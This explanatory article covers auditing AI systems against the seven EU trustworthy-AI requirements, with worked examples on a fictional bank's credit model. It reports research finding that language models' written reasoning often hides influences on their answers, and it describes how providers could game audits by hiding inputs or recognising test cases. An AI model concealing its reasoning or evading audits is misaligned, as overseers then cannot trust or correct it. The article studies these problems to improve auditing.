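# Auditing AI systems against all seven EU requirements for trustworthy AI, beyond explainability

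## The seven requirements and what it means to audit them

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the Guidelines) set out seven requirements for AI systems, from human oversight to accountability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote them. The European Commission set up this independent group in June 2018, with 52 members from civil society, universities and industry (website of the group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The Guidelines are not legally binding, but they shaped the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and researchers who design audits still organize their work by the seven requirements.

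Explainability means that a person can get an understandable reason for a system's output. It is one of three parts of the transparency requirement. An auditor who examines only explanations does not assess the other two parts or the other six requirements.

The group derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own decisions. Prevention of harm means protecting their physical and mental integrity. Fairness means equal treatment without unfair bias (the substantive side) and the chance to contest a decision and obtain redress (the procedural side). Explicability means being open about a system's purpose and capabilities and explaining its decisions as far as possible.

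Principles this general give an engineer little idea of what to build, and an auditor little idea of what to look for, so the group turned them into requirements. Autonomy became human agency and oversight, and explicability became transparency. Prevention of harm stands behind both robustness and privacy. Fairness stands behind non-discrimination and also, through its procedural side, behind accountability. Societal and environmental well-being draws on fairness and harm prevention together. In the order of the Guidelines, the requirements cover the following:

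1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own when they use the system, and somebody can supervise it, override it or decide not to use it at all.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, has a fallback plan for failures, and gives accurate and reproducible results even when conditions change.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data. It also looks after the quality and integrity of all its data and controls who can reach them.
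4. Transparency: records show which data and which model led to a decision (traceability), people get reasons for it (explainability), and they know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are (communication).
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and those it affects have a say in its design.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: this covers energy use and emissions, effects on jobs and skills, and effects on society and democracy.
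7. Accountability: somebody answers for the system and its outcomes, outsiders can audit it, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The seven requirements differ in kind. Robustness mostly concerns how a system behaves, which an auditor can test by provoking the behaviour and observing it. Accountability concerns how an organisation runs, including who approves a release and who replies to a person the system turned down. A company can have a perfectly robust model and still have nobody reading complaints. One audit method is therefore unlikely to work for both requirements.

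### ALTAI, the expert group's questionnaire

The last chapter of the Guidelines contained a first list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. The Commission piloted that list from 26 June to 1 December 2019, using two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people, and fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. Organisations also sent in examples of good practice through the AI Alliance, a Commission forum. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the revised list on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Much of the criticism seems to have concerned usability, judging by the changes the group reports: a shorter list with fewer overlaps, plainer questions, fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and a clear distinction between legal duties and recommendations.

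Many of ALTAI's questions come in pairs. The first is about a risk, such as whether users could come to rely too heavily on the system, and the second is about whether the organisation put procedures in place against it. None of ALTAI's questions sets a level that a system must reach. Most take a yes or no, but a few need a fuller answer, such as how long users will receive security updates or which environmental impacts the team has identified.

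The organisation's own people are meant to answer the questionnaire, ideally as a mixed team of developers, data scientists, buyers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. They may choose the questions that fit their case and add others. The questionnaire has no pass marks, which is reasonable because its purpose is to make them think about risks early enough to act on them.

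ALTAI does not certify anything. In its opening disclaimer, the expert group's members "do not offer any guarantee" that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements. The glossary defines an audit as an independent examination that gives third parties assurance, so a self-assessment is not an audit.

The gap is easiest to see in one of the robustness questions, "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", which means "Did you have people attack it to find its weaknesses?" A company can truthfully answer yes whether two trainees tried a few odd inputs one afternoon or a specialist firm spent a month on the job. It can also answer yes if every attack succeeded and nobody repaired anything. The answer leaves out what the attackers did, what they found, which result would have been good enough, and who outside the company has looked at any of it.

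A yes still has some use for an auditor, because it commits the company to a statement and shows what evidence to look for. If there was a red team, there should be a report with a date and the version of the system on it. Some answers are also easier to check than others. For example, ALTAI includes a question about a "stop button" or procedure for safely aborting an operation, which an auditor can ask to see and test.

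### From a claim to a verdict

Definitions of an AI audit vary but largely overlap. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that usually measures compliance with standards set in advance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata. The common core is a structured judgement, by someone able to disagree with the developer, of whether evidence supports a stated claim against stated criteria.

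Being able to disagree is a weaker condition than working for a different employer, so a company's internal audit team can meet it if the team can report bad news without being punished. Verma and colleagues point out that internal audits help developers improve a product before release. But outsiders find them less credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

The other words in the definition need an example. Imagine a bank that uses a model to approve or refuse consumer loans. The bank, the model and all the figures are invented. The bank tries the model on a test set of 10,000 applicants who belong to two groups, A and B:

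| | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

A decision is correct if the model approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The bank's credit model decides 8,500 of 10,000 cases correctly, or 85%.

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "Our model decides at least 84% of applications from our usual customers correctly." "Our model is accurate" hardly qualifies, since no result would force the bank to take it back. The 84% is an acceptance criterion, the level a result must reach for the claim to count as supported, and the bank has to set it before measuring. If the bank first finds 85% and then says that 85% was the goal, the result describes the model but doesn't test the claim.

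The exact level matters too. A sample of 10,000 carries a margin of error, which for a proportion of 0.85 is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. If the test applicants are a random sample of the bank's customers, the true figure probably lies between 84.3% and 85.7%. That clears a criterion of 84%. Against a criterion of 85% the same result would settle nothing.

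Evidence is whatever bears on the claim: measurements, but also logs, contracts, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. Two types of evidence recur under every requirement. A test is a measurement of how the system behaves, and the 85% comes from one. A control is a procedure, document or safeguard, such as a log of every refusal or a rule that a loan officer can overturn the model's decision. An auditor asks two things about a control, whether it exists and whether it works, and should not take a good answer to the first for an answer to the second. The rule about loan officers may stand in the handbook while no officer has overturned a refusal in three years. (That alone would not prove the rule useless. Perhaps the refusals were all sound.)

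Even a clean test result can mislead. In this test set 80% of the applicants would repay, so a model that approved everybody would be right 80% of the time. The bank's model, at 85%, is only five points better. The 85% figure also doesn't show whether the 1,500 errors are mostly refusals of people who would have repaid or approvals of people who would not, or how the errors are split between groups A and B. A footnote in ALTAI similarly warns that accuracy is one measure among several, and that counts of false positives and false negatives can show whether it reflects how the system really performs. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after.

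The example also gives the auditor ground truth, an independently known right answer for each applicant. A real bank finds out whether people repay only when it lends to them, so it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

None of these measurements requires an explanation of the model's decisions. An auditor can count the 1,500 errors without knowing why the model made them. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. They use transparency to mean the availability of information about a system, explainability to mean making its workings understandable to people, and auditability to mean the capacity for systematic and independent evaluation. They say even an opaque system can be auditable if its makers keep documents, logs and traceable data, but that good explanations make an audit easier.

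### What the auditor gets to see

How much an auditor can find out depends on access, and the usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's internals. For a neural network, these are the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate values as the network processes an input) and the gradients (how the output would shift if one of those numbers changed). Grey-box access falls in between. For example, an auditor might see the probability behind each output but not the weights. Casper and colleagues added a further category, outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results and technical help from the developer's staff.

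Each level of access permits different work. Queries are enough to run a test set or try out attacks by hand. With access to the internals, auditors can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the system fail, study the mechanism behind a particular behaviour, or train the model a little further to see whether it has hidden harmful abilities. They need documents, data and access to staff to judge how the developer collected the data or why it chose one method over another. Access at one level does not guarantee the information available at another. An auditor who has all the weights of the bank's credit model may still not know which customers' records the bank trained it on, or who picked the 10,000 test applicants.

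*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues that queries alone are not enough for a serious audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones they thought of, and they miss rare failures. A system can pass a simple statistical check for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for just those cases without fixing the flaw.

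*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whereas documents can describe a system that differs from the one in use. Auditors can also repeat queries easily and use them to see how the system would behave in practice.

The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The right balance between them probably depends on the system. Casper and colleagues had state-of-the-art models in mind, where a great deal is hidden in the internals. For a credit model with a few dozen inputs, an auditor may learn more from the history of the data than from the weights.

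In practice, an auditor's access depends on their role. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how outside researchers are typically limited to queries, while a company's internal teams may see everything. Competition has made many companies more secretive about data and model design, although some, such as the developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish part of these details. Outside researchers and ordinary users often observe real-world behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, so no single party has a complete view.

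### How much of the list can an auditor test?

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), a framework from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, offers a rough answer. The team took the duties that the AI Act imposes on high-risk systems, meaning those in categories with detailed rules, such as creditworthiness scoring. They sorted these duties under the seven requirements and broke each requirement into smaller parts. For every part, they looked for recognised ways of checking in ISO standards, EU data protection law, the audit manual of ISACA (a professional association of IT auditors) and, where those offered none, the research literature. The framework labels each method by its target (the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product) and by its type (test or control, in much the same sense as above).

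The types divide very unevenly:

| Requirement | Methods | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | 5 |
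| All seven | 44 | 11 | 33 |

Nearly half of the tests are for robustness. The only privacy test checks that data are encrypted, and the only well-being test is about tracking energy use. Both transparency tests concern explainability, while traceability and communication are covered by controls. The team also added four headings for duties that the Guidelines cover only in part: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. These headings add 22 methods, two of which are tests.

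This evidence suggests that explainability, like robustness, is among the more testable requirements, and that an auditor of the others will spend much more time on procedures and records than on measurements. That seems roughly right, and it affects what access auditors need, because querying a system reveals very little about whether a control works. The exact proportions are less reliable because they reflect one team's choices about what to include and how finely to divide it. Tamper-evident logs, for instance, appear under both oversight and accountability. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that any mapping from law to technical methods involves "interpretive judgement" and offer theirs as a reference to refine, not as a fixed checklist.

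The labels are also debatable. Manual override counts as a control, but the auditor has to confirm that a human operator can take over at any time, and the obvious way to do that is to have an operator try, which is a test. Conversely, several of the tests only check whether testing takes place. For stress testing, the auditor assesses whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases"; for red teaming, whether adversarial testing is done; and for fairness, whether somebody applies fairness metrics across protected groups. A developer could satisfy all three with terrible results. ALTAI's yes-or-no questions have the same weakness, but this framework is meant for auditors. Of the five robustness tests, only the calibration check, which compares the system's stated confidence with its actual performance, is purely about how the system behaves.

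The team tried the framework on a real system from a Swedish car manufacturer that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some methods carried over well, such as running the system under heavy simulated traffic and attacking it with manipulated messages. The fairness entries seem to fit less well. Under bias in the data, the team recorded that the attack data were balanced so that detection would work equally well across types of attack, which is sensible engineering but doesn't address bias against groups of people. Under the participation of affected users and communities, it recorded that security experts and engineers had reviewed the design. Well-being has no entry. These may be fair adaptations, since an intrusion detector may raise few questions of discrimination, but they also show that a system can get credit under a requirement for something the requirement doesn't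 cover.

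## How explainability is audited

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* contains two questions on explainability: did the organisation explain the system's decisions to its users, and does it continuously survey them on whether they understand those decisions? An auditor can check both answers quickly by asking for a few of the explanations and the latest survey results. At the bank, however, the users are the loan officers who work with the model. Applicants are "subjects" in ALTAI's terms, not users, so the bank could answer yes to both questions without ever giving a refused applicant a reason. This looks like an oversight, because in its introduction to the questions the expert group wants everyone affected to understand a decision well enough to contest it.

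The group also concedes that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these "blackboxes" it recommends substitutes, such as traceability and openness about what the system can and can't do. In its view, how much explanation a system needs depends on how badly a wrong output could hurt people.

The survey also has poor construct validity because it measures the loan officers' confidence rather than their understanding. Even if 90% of them report that they understand the model's decisions, they may be wrong about what it does and feel confident because the explanations are short and sound sensible.

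An auditor can assess explanations better by measuring their faithfulness and usefulness separately. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and usefulness is how much it helps people, for example to predict the model's decisions or to contest one.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

Suppose the bank's credit model gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100 and approves those who reach 60. One applicant, Ms Novak, scores 48. The bank's explanation tool ranks the reasons: her two missed payments come first, her existing debt second and her short time in her current job third. In a deletion test, the auditor removes the stated reasons and observes whether the score reacts as the ranking implies:

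1. Run the model on Ms Novak's real data and record the score.
2. Replace the top-ranked input with a neutral value, such as the typical applicant's zero missed payments, and run the model again.
3. Restore the real value and do the same with each of the other inputs.
4. Compare the size of the changes with the ranking.
5. Repeat this for several hundred applicants, and again with random rankings as a baseline.

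| Input replaced | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | |
| Missed payments | 61 | +13 |
| Existing debt | 54 | +6 |
| Time in current job | 49 | +1 |

The ranking for Ms Novak passes the test. If the bank had told her that her short time in the job was the main reason, the test would have shown the error, because changing that input raises her score by only one point. The baseline is needed because some rankings will be right by chance. With three inputs, a random ranking puts the most influential one first a third of the time.

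In a common variant, the auditor removes the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on, and plots the score after each step. The faster the score changes, the better the ranking.

The result depends on what counts as neutral. Using the typical applicant can produce a different ranking from using the typical approved applicant. Replacing one input can also create a person who couldn't exist. If a 23-year-old applicant is given the typical nine years in the current job, the model scores somebody who started work at 14. It has probably never processed such a case, so its score may reflect how unusual the case is more than how important the input is.

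### Testing usefulness by simulation

A forward-simulation test measures whether people who have seen explanations can predict the model's decisions better than people who haven't. The auditor could recruit 200 volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups of 100. Both groups study 30 past applications and the model's decisions on them, but only one group also sees the explanations. Both groups then predict, without explanations, whether the model will approve each of 20 new applications.

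The explanations have to be removed before the prediction phase, because a text that begins "Refused owing to" reveals the decision. Half of the 20 new applications should be approvals and half refusals, so that nobody can score well by always predicting approval.

Say the group without explanations gets 65% of its 2,000 predictions right and the group with explanations gets 73%. The explanations then improved prediction by 8 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 3 points either way if all the predictions were independent. It is actually larger, because a person who has misunderstood the model will get many of their 20 predictions wrong.

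The volunteers should resemble the people the bank wrote the explanations for. Loan officers see hundreds of cases and benefit from a general picture of the model, whereas Ms Novak wants to know what went wrong in her own case and whether to object. The auditor could show volunteers like her a single application with its explanation, change one input and ask whether the decision would now be different.

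The two tests can give opposite results. The model's complete formula is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it. An unfaithful explanation can also do well in simulation. Suppose the model relies heavily on postcodes, but the bank names low income as the reason. Because income and postcode are correlated, volunteers who believe the bank may still predict the decisions quite well, so simulation alone would not reveal that the stated reason is wrong.

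### Why the results are hard to settle

Explanation methods often disagree, even when each is applied correctly. Suppose a bank's credit model deducts 20 points from the score of anyone with missed payments, high debt or both, and an applicant has both. A method that changes one input at a time gives each input zero points, because the other still triggers the deduction. A cumulative method, which removes the inputs one after another, assigns all 20 points to the one removed second. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, average over every possible order and give each input 10 points. Because each method defines importance differently, a bank that is free to choose among them can pick the explanation it prefers.

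To tell which explanation method is right, an auditor would need ground truth, a list of the factors that actually determined the model's output. A simple scorecard that adds up points provides this list, but a complex model usually doesn't. Auditors can partly get around this by training a small model to depend on an input they have chosen and checking whether the explanation tool finds it. Failing this check is reason to doubt a tool, but a tool that passes may still fail on the much more complicated model being audited.

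The bank may also not want the true reasons to come out. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) points out that a company controls both its model and the setup of its explanation tool, and cites two 2019 studies in which researchers manipulated explanation tools into producing the output they wanted. The simplest method is to leave a reason out. Suppose the tool never lists postcodes, and that replacing Ms Novak's postcode with a typical one would lift her score from 48 to 63. That is a larger change than any of the stated reasons would produce, but an auditor who deletes only the stated reasons won't notice it. The auditor has to know every input the model receives and vary each one. A provider could go further and build a system that recognises artificial test inputs and handles them differently from real applications.

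### How many cases an outsider needs

Refused applicants who distrust the bank might pool their letters to check whether the explanations are made up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many cases they would need.

In their framework, an explanation for applicant $x$ is a pair $(R_x, g_x)$: a region $R_x$ of similar applicants and a simple rule $g_x$ that should reproduce the model's decisions within it. "We refuse people with two or more missed payments and debts above half their income" fits this form. The region is everybody who matches the description, and the rule is "refuse". The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision,

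$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x') \mid x'\in R_x\right],$$

where $f$ is the model, $E$ the explanation method and $\mu$ the distribution of applicants. The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%, and tries to estimate $L_\gamma(E,f)$, the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss of $\gamma$ or more. The only material is a random sample of $n$ applicants with their decisions and explanations.

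Whether an auditor can check an explanation against a sample of applicants depends on the locality $\lambda$, the share of all applicants who fall into the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is 1%, a sample of 10,000 will include about 100 people from that region, and the auditor can see whether the explanation's rule fits them. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, the sample will almost always include nobody from that region except the applicant who received the explanation, so the auditor has nothing to check the rule against.

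Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for every auditing procedure there is some model and some explanation method with locality $\lambda$ for which the procedure gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, as long as

$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}.$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and $\epsilon$ is the larger of two permitted errors, the relative error in the threshold ($\epsilon_1$) and the error in the estimate ($\epsilon_2$). For small permitted errors, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The proof assumes yes-or-no decisions, permitted errors below $1/48$, $\gamma$ below $1/3$ and $\lambda$ below $\epsilon_2^2$. It also assumes that the data do not pile up on exact points, which in practice holds if one input, such as body weight, varies continuously.

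A second theorem gives the good news. Some auditor can always succeed with about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This auditor splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations for the other. So large regions make auditing feasible.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. If a point on the outer sphere is explained with a linear rule that applies within a ball around it, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of that region or the region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, that limit is about one case in 69 trillion.

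The result is less bleak for the bank than it sounds, because the lower bound guarantees only that bad cases exist, and data on loan applicants doesn't form nested spheres. The two researchers think that explanations given as simple ranges can be auditable for tables with few inputs, and they expect the worst problems with images. Their framework doesn't cover Shapley values, because it isn't clear which region such an explanation describes.

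They conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations can't audit explanations of complex models, and that only a third party with more access could. That seems right for the pooled letters. But the auditor in the theorem can't choose which cases to see. An auditor who may submit invented applicants can place a thousand of them inside Ms Novak's region and see the decisions. If they resemble real people closely enough, this may be enough to audit explanations of a credit model without any access to its internals. Even then, a low loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the model's decisions and mislead in some other way.

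### What a legally useful metric would need

Auditors with better access still have to choose a metric. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues derived four conditions for metrics from the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. A metric should be risk-focused, measuring whether explanations help people judge the risks to the rights of those affected. It should be model-agnostic, so it works for every type of system under the Act. It should be goal-aware, because a loan officer, a developer and a standards body need different things from an explanation. And it should be intelligible and accessible, which excludes metrics that are trade secrets or whose results nobody can reproduce.

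The last condition is hard to meet when tests involve people. Two of the survey's eight groups of metrics depend on evaluations by human subjects, and Sovrano and colleagues give subjective evaluation as an example of what makes results irreproducible. The objection is fair for satisfaction ratings but weaker for forward simulation, where each prediction is either right or wrong. Even there, a new group of volunteers would produce a slightly different score.

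The survey also separates explainability from truthfulness, on the grounds that a wrong explanation can be a high-quality one, as has often happened in science. This separation is defensible as philosophy but dangerous in an audit, because a bank could score well on explainability with a clear, relevant and false account of its model. An auditor who adopts such a metric also needs to test whether the explanations accurately reflect how the model works. *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (2022), by the same team, warned that without standardised metrics, manufacturers would have room for discretion and possibly abuse.

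### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not always a faithful explanation of the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested its faithfulness with a method similar to the deletion test. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

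*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, by asking them to compare two things and then asking the same question in reverse. A model that answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" has contradicted itself. If it does so consistently, with plausible arguments each time, the arguments probably came after the answer. By this measure, the rate of unfaithful reasoning was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

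The same model looks poor on one test and nearly perfect on the other because the tests measure different failures, leaving out an influence and arguing backwards from a conclusion. Neither rate alone measures the model's overall faithfulness. All of these models are also old by now, so if the bank used a language model to assess loan files, its auditor should run such tests on the version in use. The auditor could add a sentence to a file, such as "The branch manager knows this family", and check whether the decision changes and, if it does, whether the written reasoning mentions that sentence.

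### The legal criteria

EU law gives two audiences rights to explanations. One is the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it, must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover, where applicable, the system's capacity to supply information that helps explain its output. An auditor can check whether the instructions are complete, but a simulation test with loan officers would be better evidence that people can interpret the output. These rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the industry federation Leaseurope.

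Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer's decision based on a high-risk system's output has a significant adverse effect on them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right exists only where no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on that reading it already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so how much practical force Article 86 has before December 2027 is debatable.

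The most detailed criteria come from a data protection ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, neither of which explained the refusal.

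The Court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal criterion. Usefulness is also a legal criterion, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the system doesn't remove the duty to explain the decision. If the score the agency sent differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency has to explain the difference.

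For profiling of this type, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such explanations are unusually easy to audit. If the bank writes to Ms Novak, "Without your two missed payments we would have approved you", the auditor removes the missed payments, reruns the model and gets 61, which is enough for approval, so the statement is true. But it leaves out her postcode, which matters more. Because a true explanation can still be selective, an auditor should also check how the bank chooses which one to give.

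An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer to receive much more: the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. If a company invokes trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court ruled out a blanket exemption for trade secrets like the one in Austrian law. In effect, this moves verification from the customer to somebody with better access, much as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend.

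An automatic refusal by the bank falls under the GDPR right. If a loan officer considered the score and really made the decision, Article 86 becomes relevant. The consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues persuasively that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should carry over to Article 86, since both laws use the word and both exist so that people can defend their rights. BEUC also wants explanations to let consumers detect biased data or a lack of human oversight. This is harder to find in Article 86, which refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements, and BEUC itself is asking the EU for guidelines to settle the matter.

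### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The communication part of the transparency requirement includes a duty that is much easier to audit. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's guidance (2026) sets four conditions: there must be an AI system, intended for a two-way exchange, in direct contact, with a natural person.

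The Article 50 duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI covers the bank's chatbot for loan applications but not its credit model, because applicants never interact with the model. A separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them will cover the credit model. To test the chatbot, the auditor opens a conversation as an ordinary customer on every channel the bank offers, and records whether a clear notice appears in time and whether a screen reader picks it up. The bank doesn't need a notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are dealing with an AI, but *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. An auditor in doubt could show the opening messages to a panel and ask who they think is writing.

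Replies that staff have properly reviewed and sent themselves are exempt, but it is not enough that an employee could step in. The auditor therefore has to check how often staff change or stop a draft, and how long they spend on each.

### Five questions for comparing the requirements

Robustness, privacy and the other requirements call for very different methods, and five comparison questions make it possible to set them side by side. What does the auditor measure? Is there ground truth? Is there an agreed unit and threshold? What access does the auditor need? How could the audited party sway the result? For explainability and the AI notice, the answers are:

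| | Faithfulness | Usefulness | AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Change in output when the auditor alters the stated reasons | Gain in people's ability to predict the model | Presence, timing and clarity of the notice |
| Ground truth | Rarely, except for simple or purpose-built models | Yes, the model's own decisions | Yes for presence and timing; clarity is a judgement |
| Unit and threshold | Several competing scores, no agreed threshold | Percentage points, no agreed threshold | Timing fixed by law, no numerical standard for clarity |
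| Access | Queries with invented inputs, plus the list of all inputs | Sample decisions, explanations and suitable participants | The same as any customer |
| Ways to sway the result | Choosing a favourable method or neutral value; hiding inputs | Choosing easy cases or expert participants | Showing the notice only to known test accounts |

Without an agreed threshold, the bank has to set its own acceptance criterion. It might claim that for at least 90% of refused applicants, the reason it lists first is the input whose replacement changes the score most. An auditor can test that claim in a day. But nobody has established that 90% is enough, and up to 10% of refused applicants would still get a letter with the wrong main reason.

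## Technical robustness and safety

No AI system is robust to every disturbance. An image classifier that copes with blurred photographs may fail on the same scenes in fog, and neither result predicts how it will handle deliberate attempts to fool it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties robustness to a specific claim, which must state the system, the disturbance, the behaviour to measure and the acceptance criterion.

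The claim "The bank's credit model is robust" can't be tested because it specifies only the system. A testable version would be "Version 3.2 of our credit model correctly decides at least 80% of applications from our usual customers when stated incomes contain random errors of up to 10% in either direction."

The version number matters because the old results may not hold after the model is retrained. The 10% figure should be based on evidence. The bank could compare stated incomes with payslips for a few hundred applicants. If errors of 25% are common, the test is too mild.

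The claim should also specify the system's boundaries. If a software update makes the bank's data feed deliver monthly incomes instead of annual ones, the model will receive figures 12 times too small and reject nearly every applicant, even though it hasn't changed. Testing the model alone can't reveal this fault. One practitioner in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues said that failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

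### Accuracy and its sampling error

Accuracy without any disturbance is the baseline for the other tests. The bank's model decides 85% of its 10,000 test cases correctly, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. To halve that margin, the bank would need four times as many test cases. The margin is much wider for small groups. If the test set contains 150 self-employed applicants and the model decides 85% of their cases correctly, the margin is 5.7 points, so a claim about self-employed customers needs a larger sample of that group.

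The margin covers only random sampling error, not defects in the test data, such as wrong labels or applicants whose data the bank had already used for training. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test applicants also appear in the training data, and the model gets 980 of them right because it has in effect memorised them. Among the other 9,000 it gets 7,520 right, or 83.6%, which is below the 84% criterion that the bank seemed to have met. An auditor needs both data sets to discover the overlap, so querying the model isn't enough to verify even a simple accuracy claim.

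### Noise and shifted data

To test the claim about income errors, the auditor creates the errors:

1. Multiply each test applicant's stated income by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. Run the model on the altered applications and count the correct decisions.
3. Repeat with fresh random factors, to check that the result doesn't depend on one lucky draw.
4. Compare the average with the criterion.

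The right answers stay the same, because a mistake on a form doesn't change whether the person would repay. The bank's model gets 81% right, with a margin of error of 0.8 points. The true figure therefore probably lies between 80.2% and 81.8%, and the model passes narrowly. With 5,000 test applicants, the margin would have been 1.1 points, and the same 81% would not have been enough to tell whether the model passes.

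Testing at a single severity can make a model look more robust than it is. The auditor should also try errors of 5% and 20%, because accuracy may hold up well to 10% and then collapse. For images, the equivalent tests add blur, fog or lighting changes at several strengths. The audit report should give the testing tool's settings and the reasons for choosing them, since a developer who tries many settings can pick the one where the model looks best.

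Shifted data are harder to simulate. In one type of shift, the mix of applicants changes, for example when the bank opens a branch in a university town and receives many more applications from students. If the bank has lent to some students before, the auditor can test the model on them separately. In the other type, the same sort of people start to behave differently. When interest rates rise, applicants who would once have repaid may default, and nobody will know which ones do until the loans have run for a year or two.

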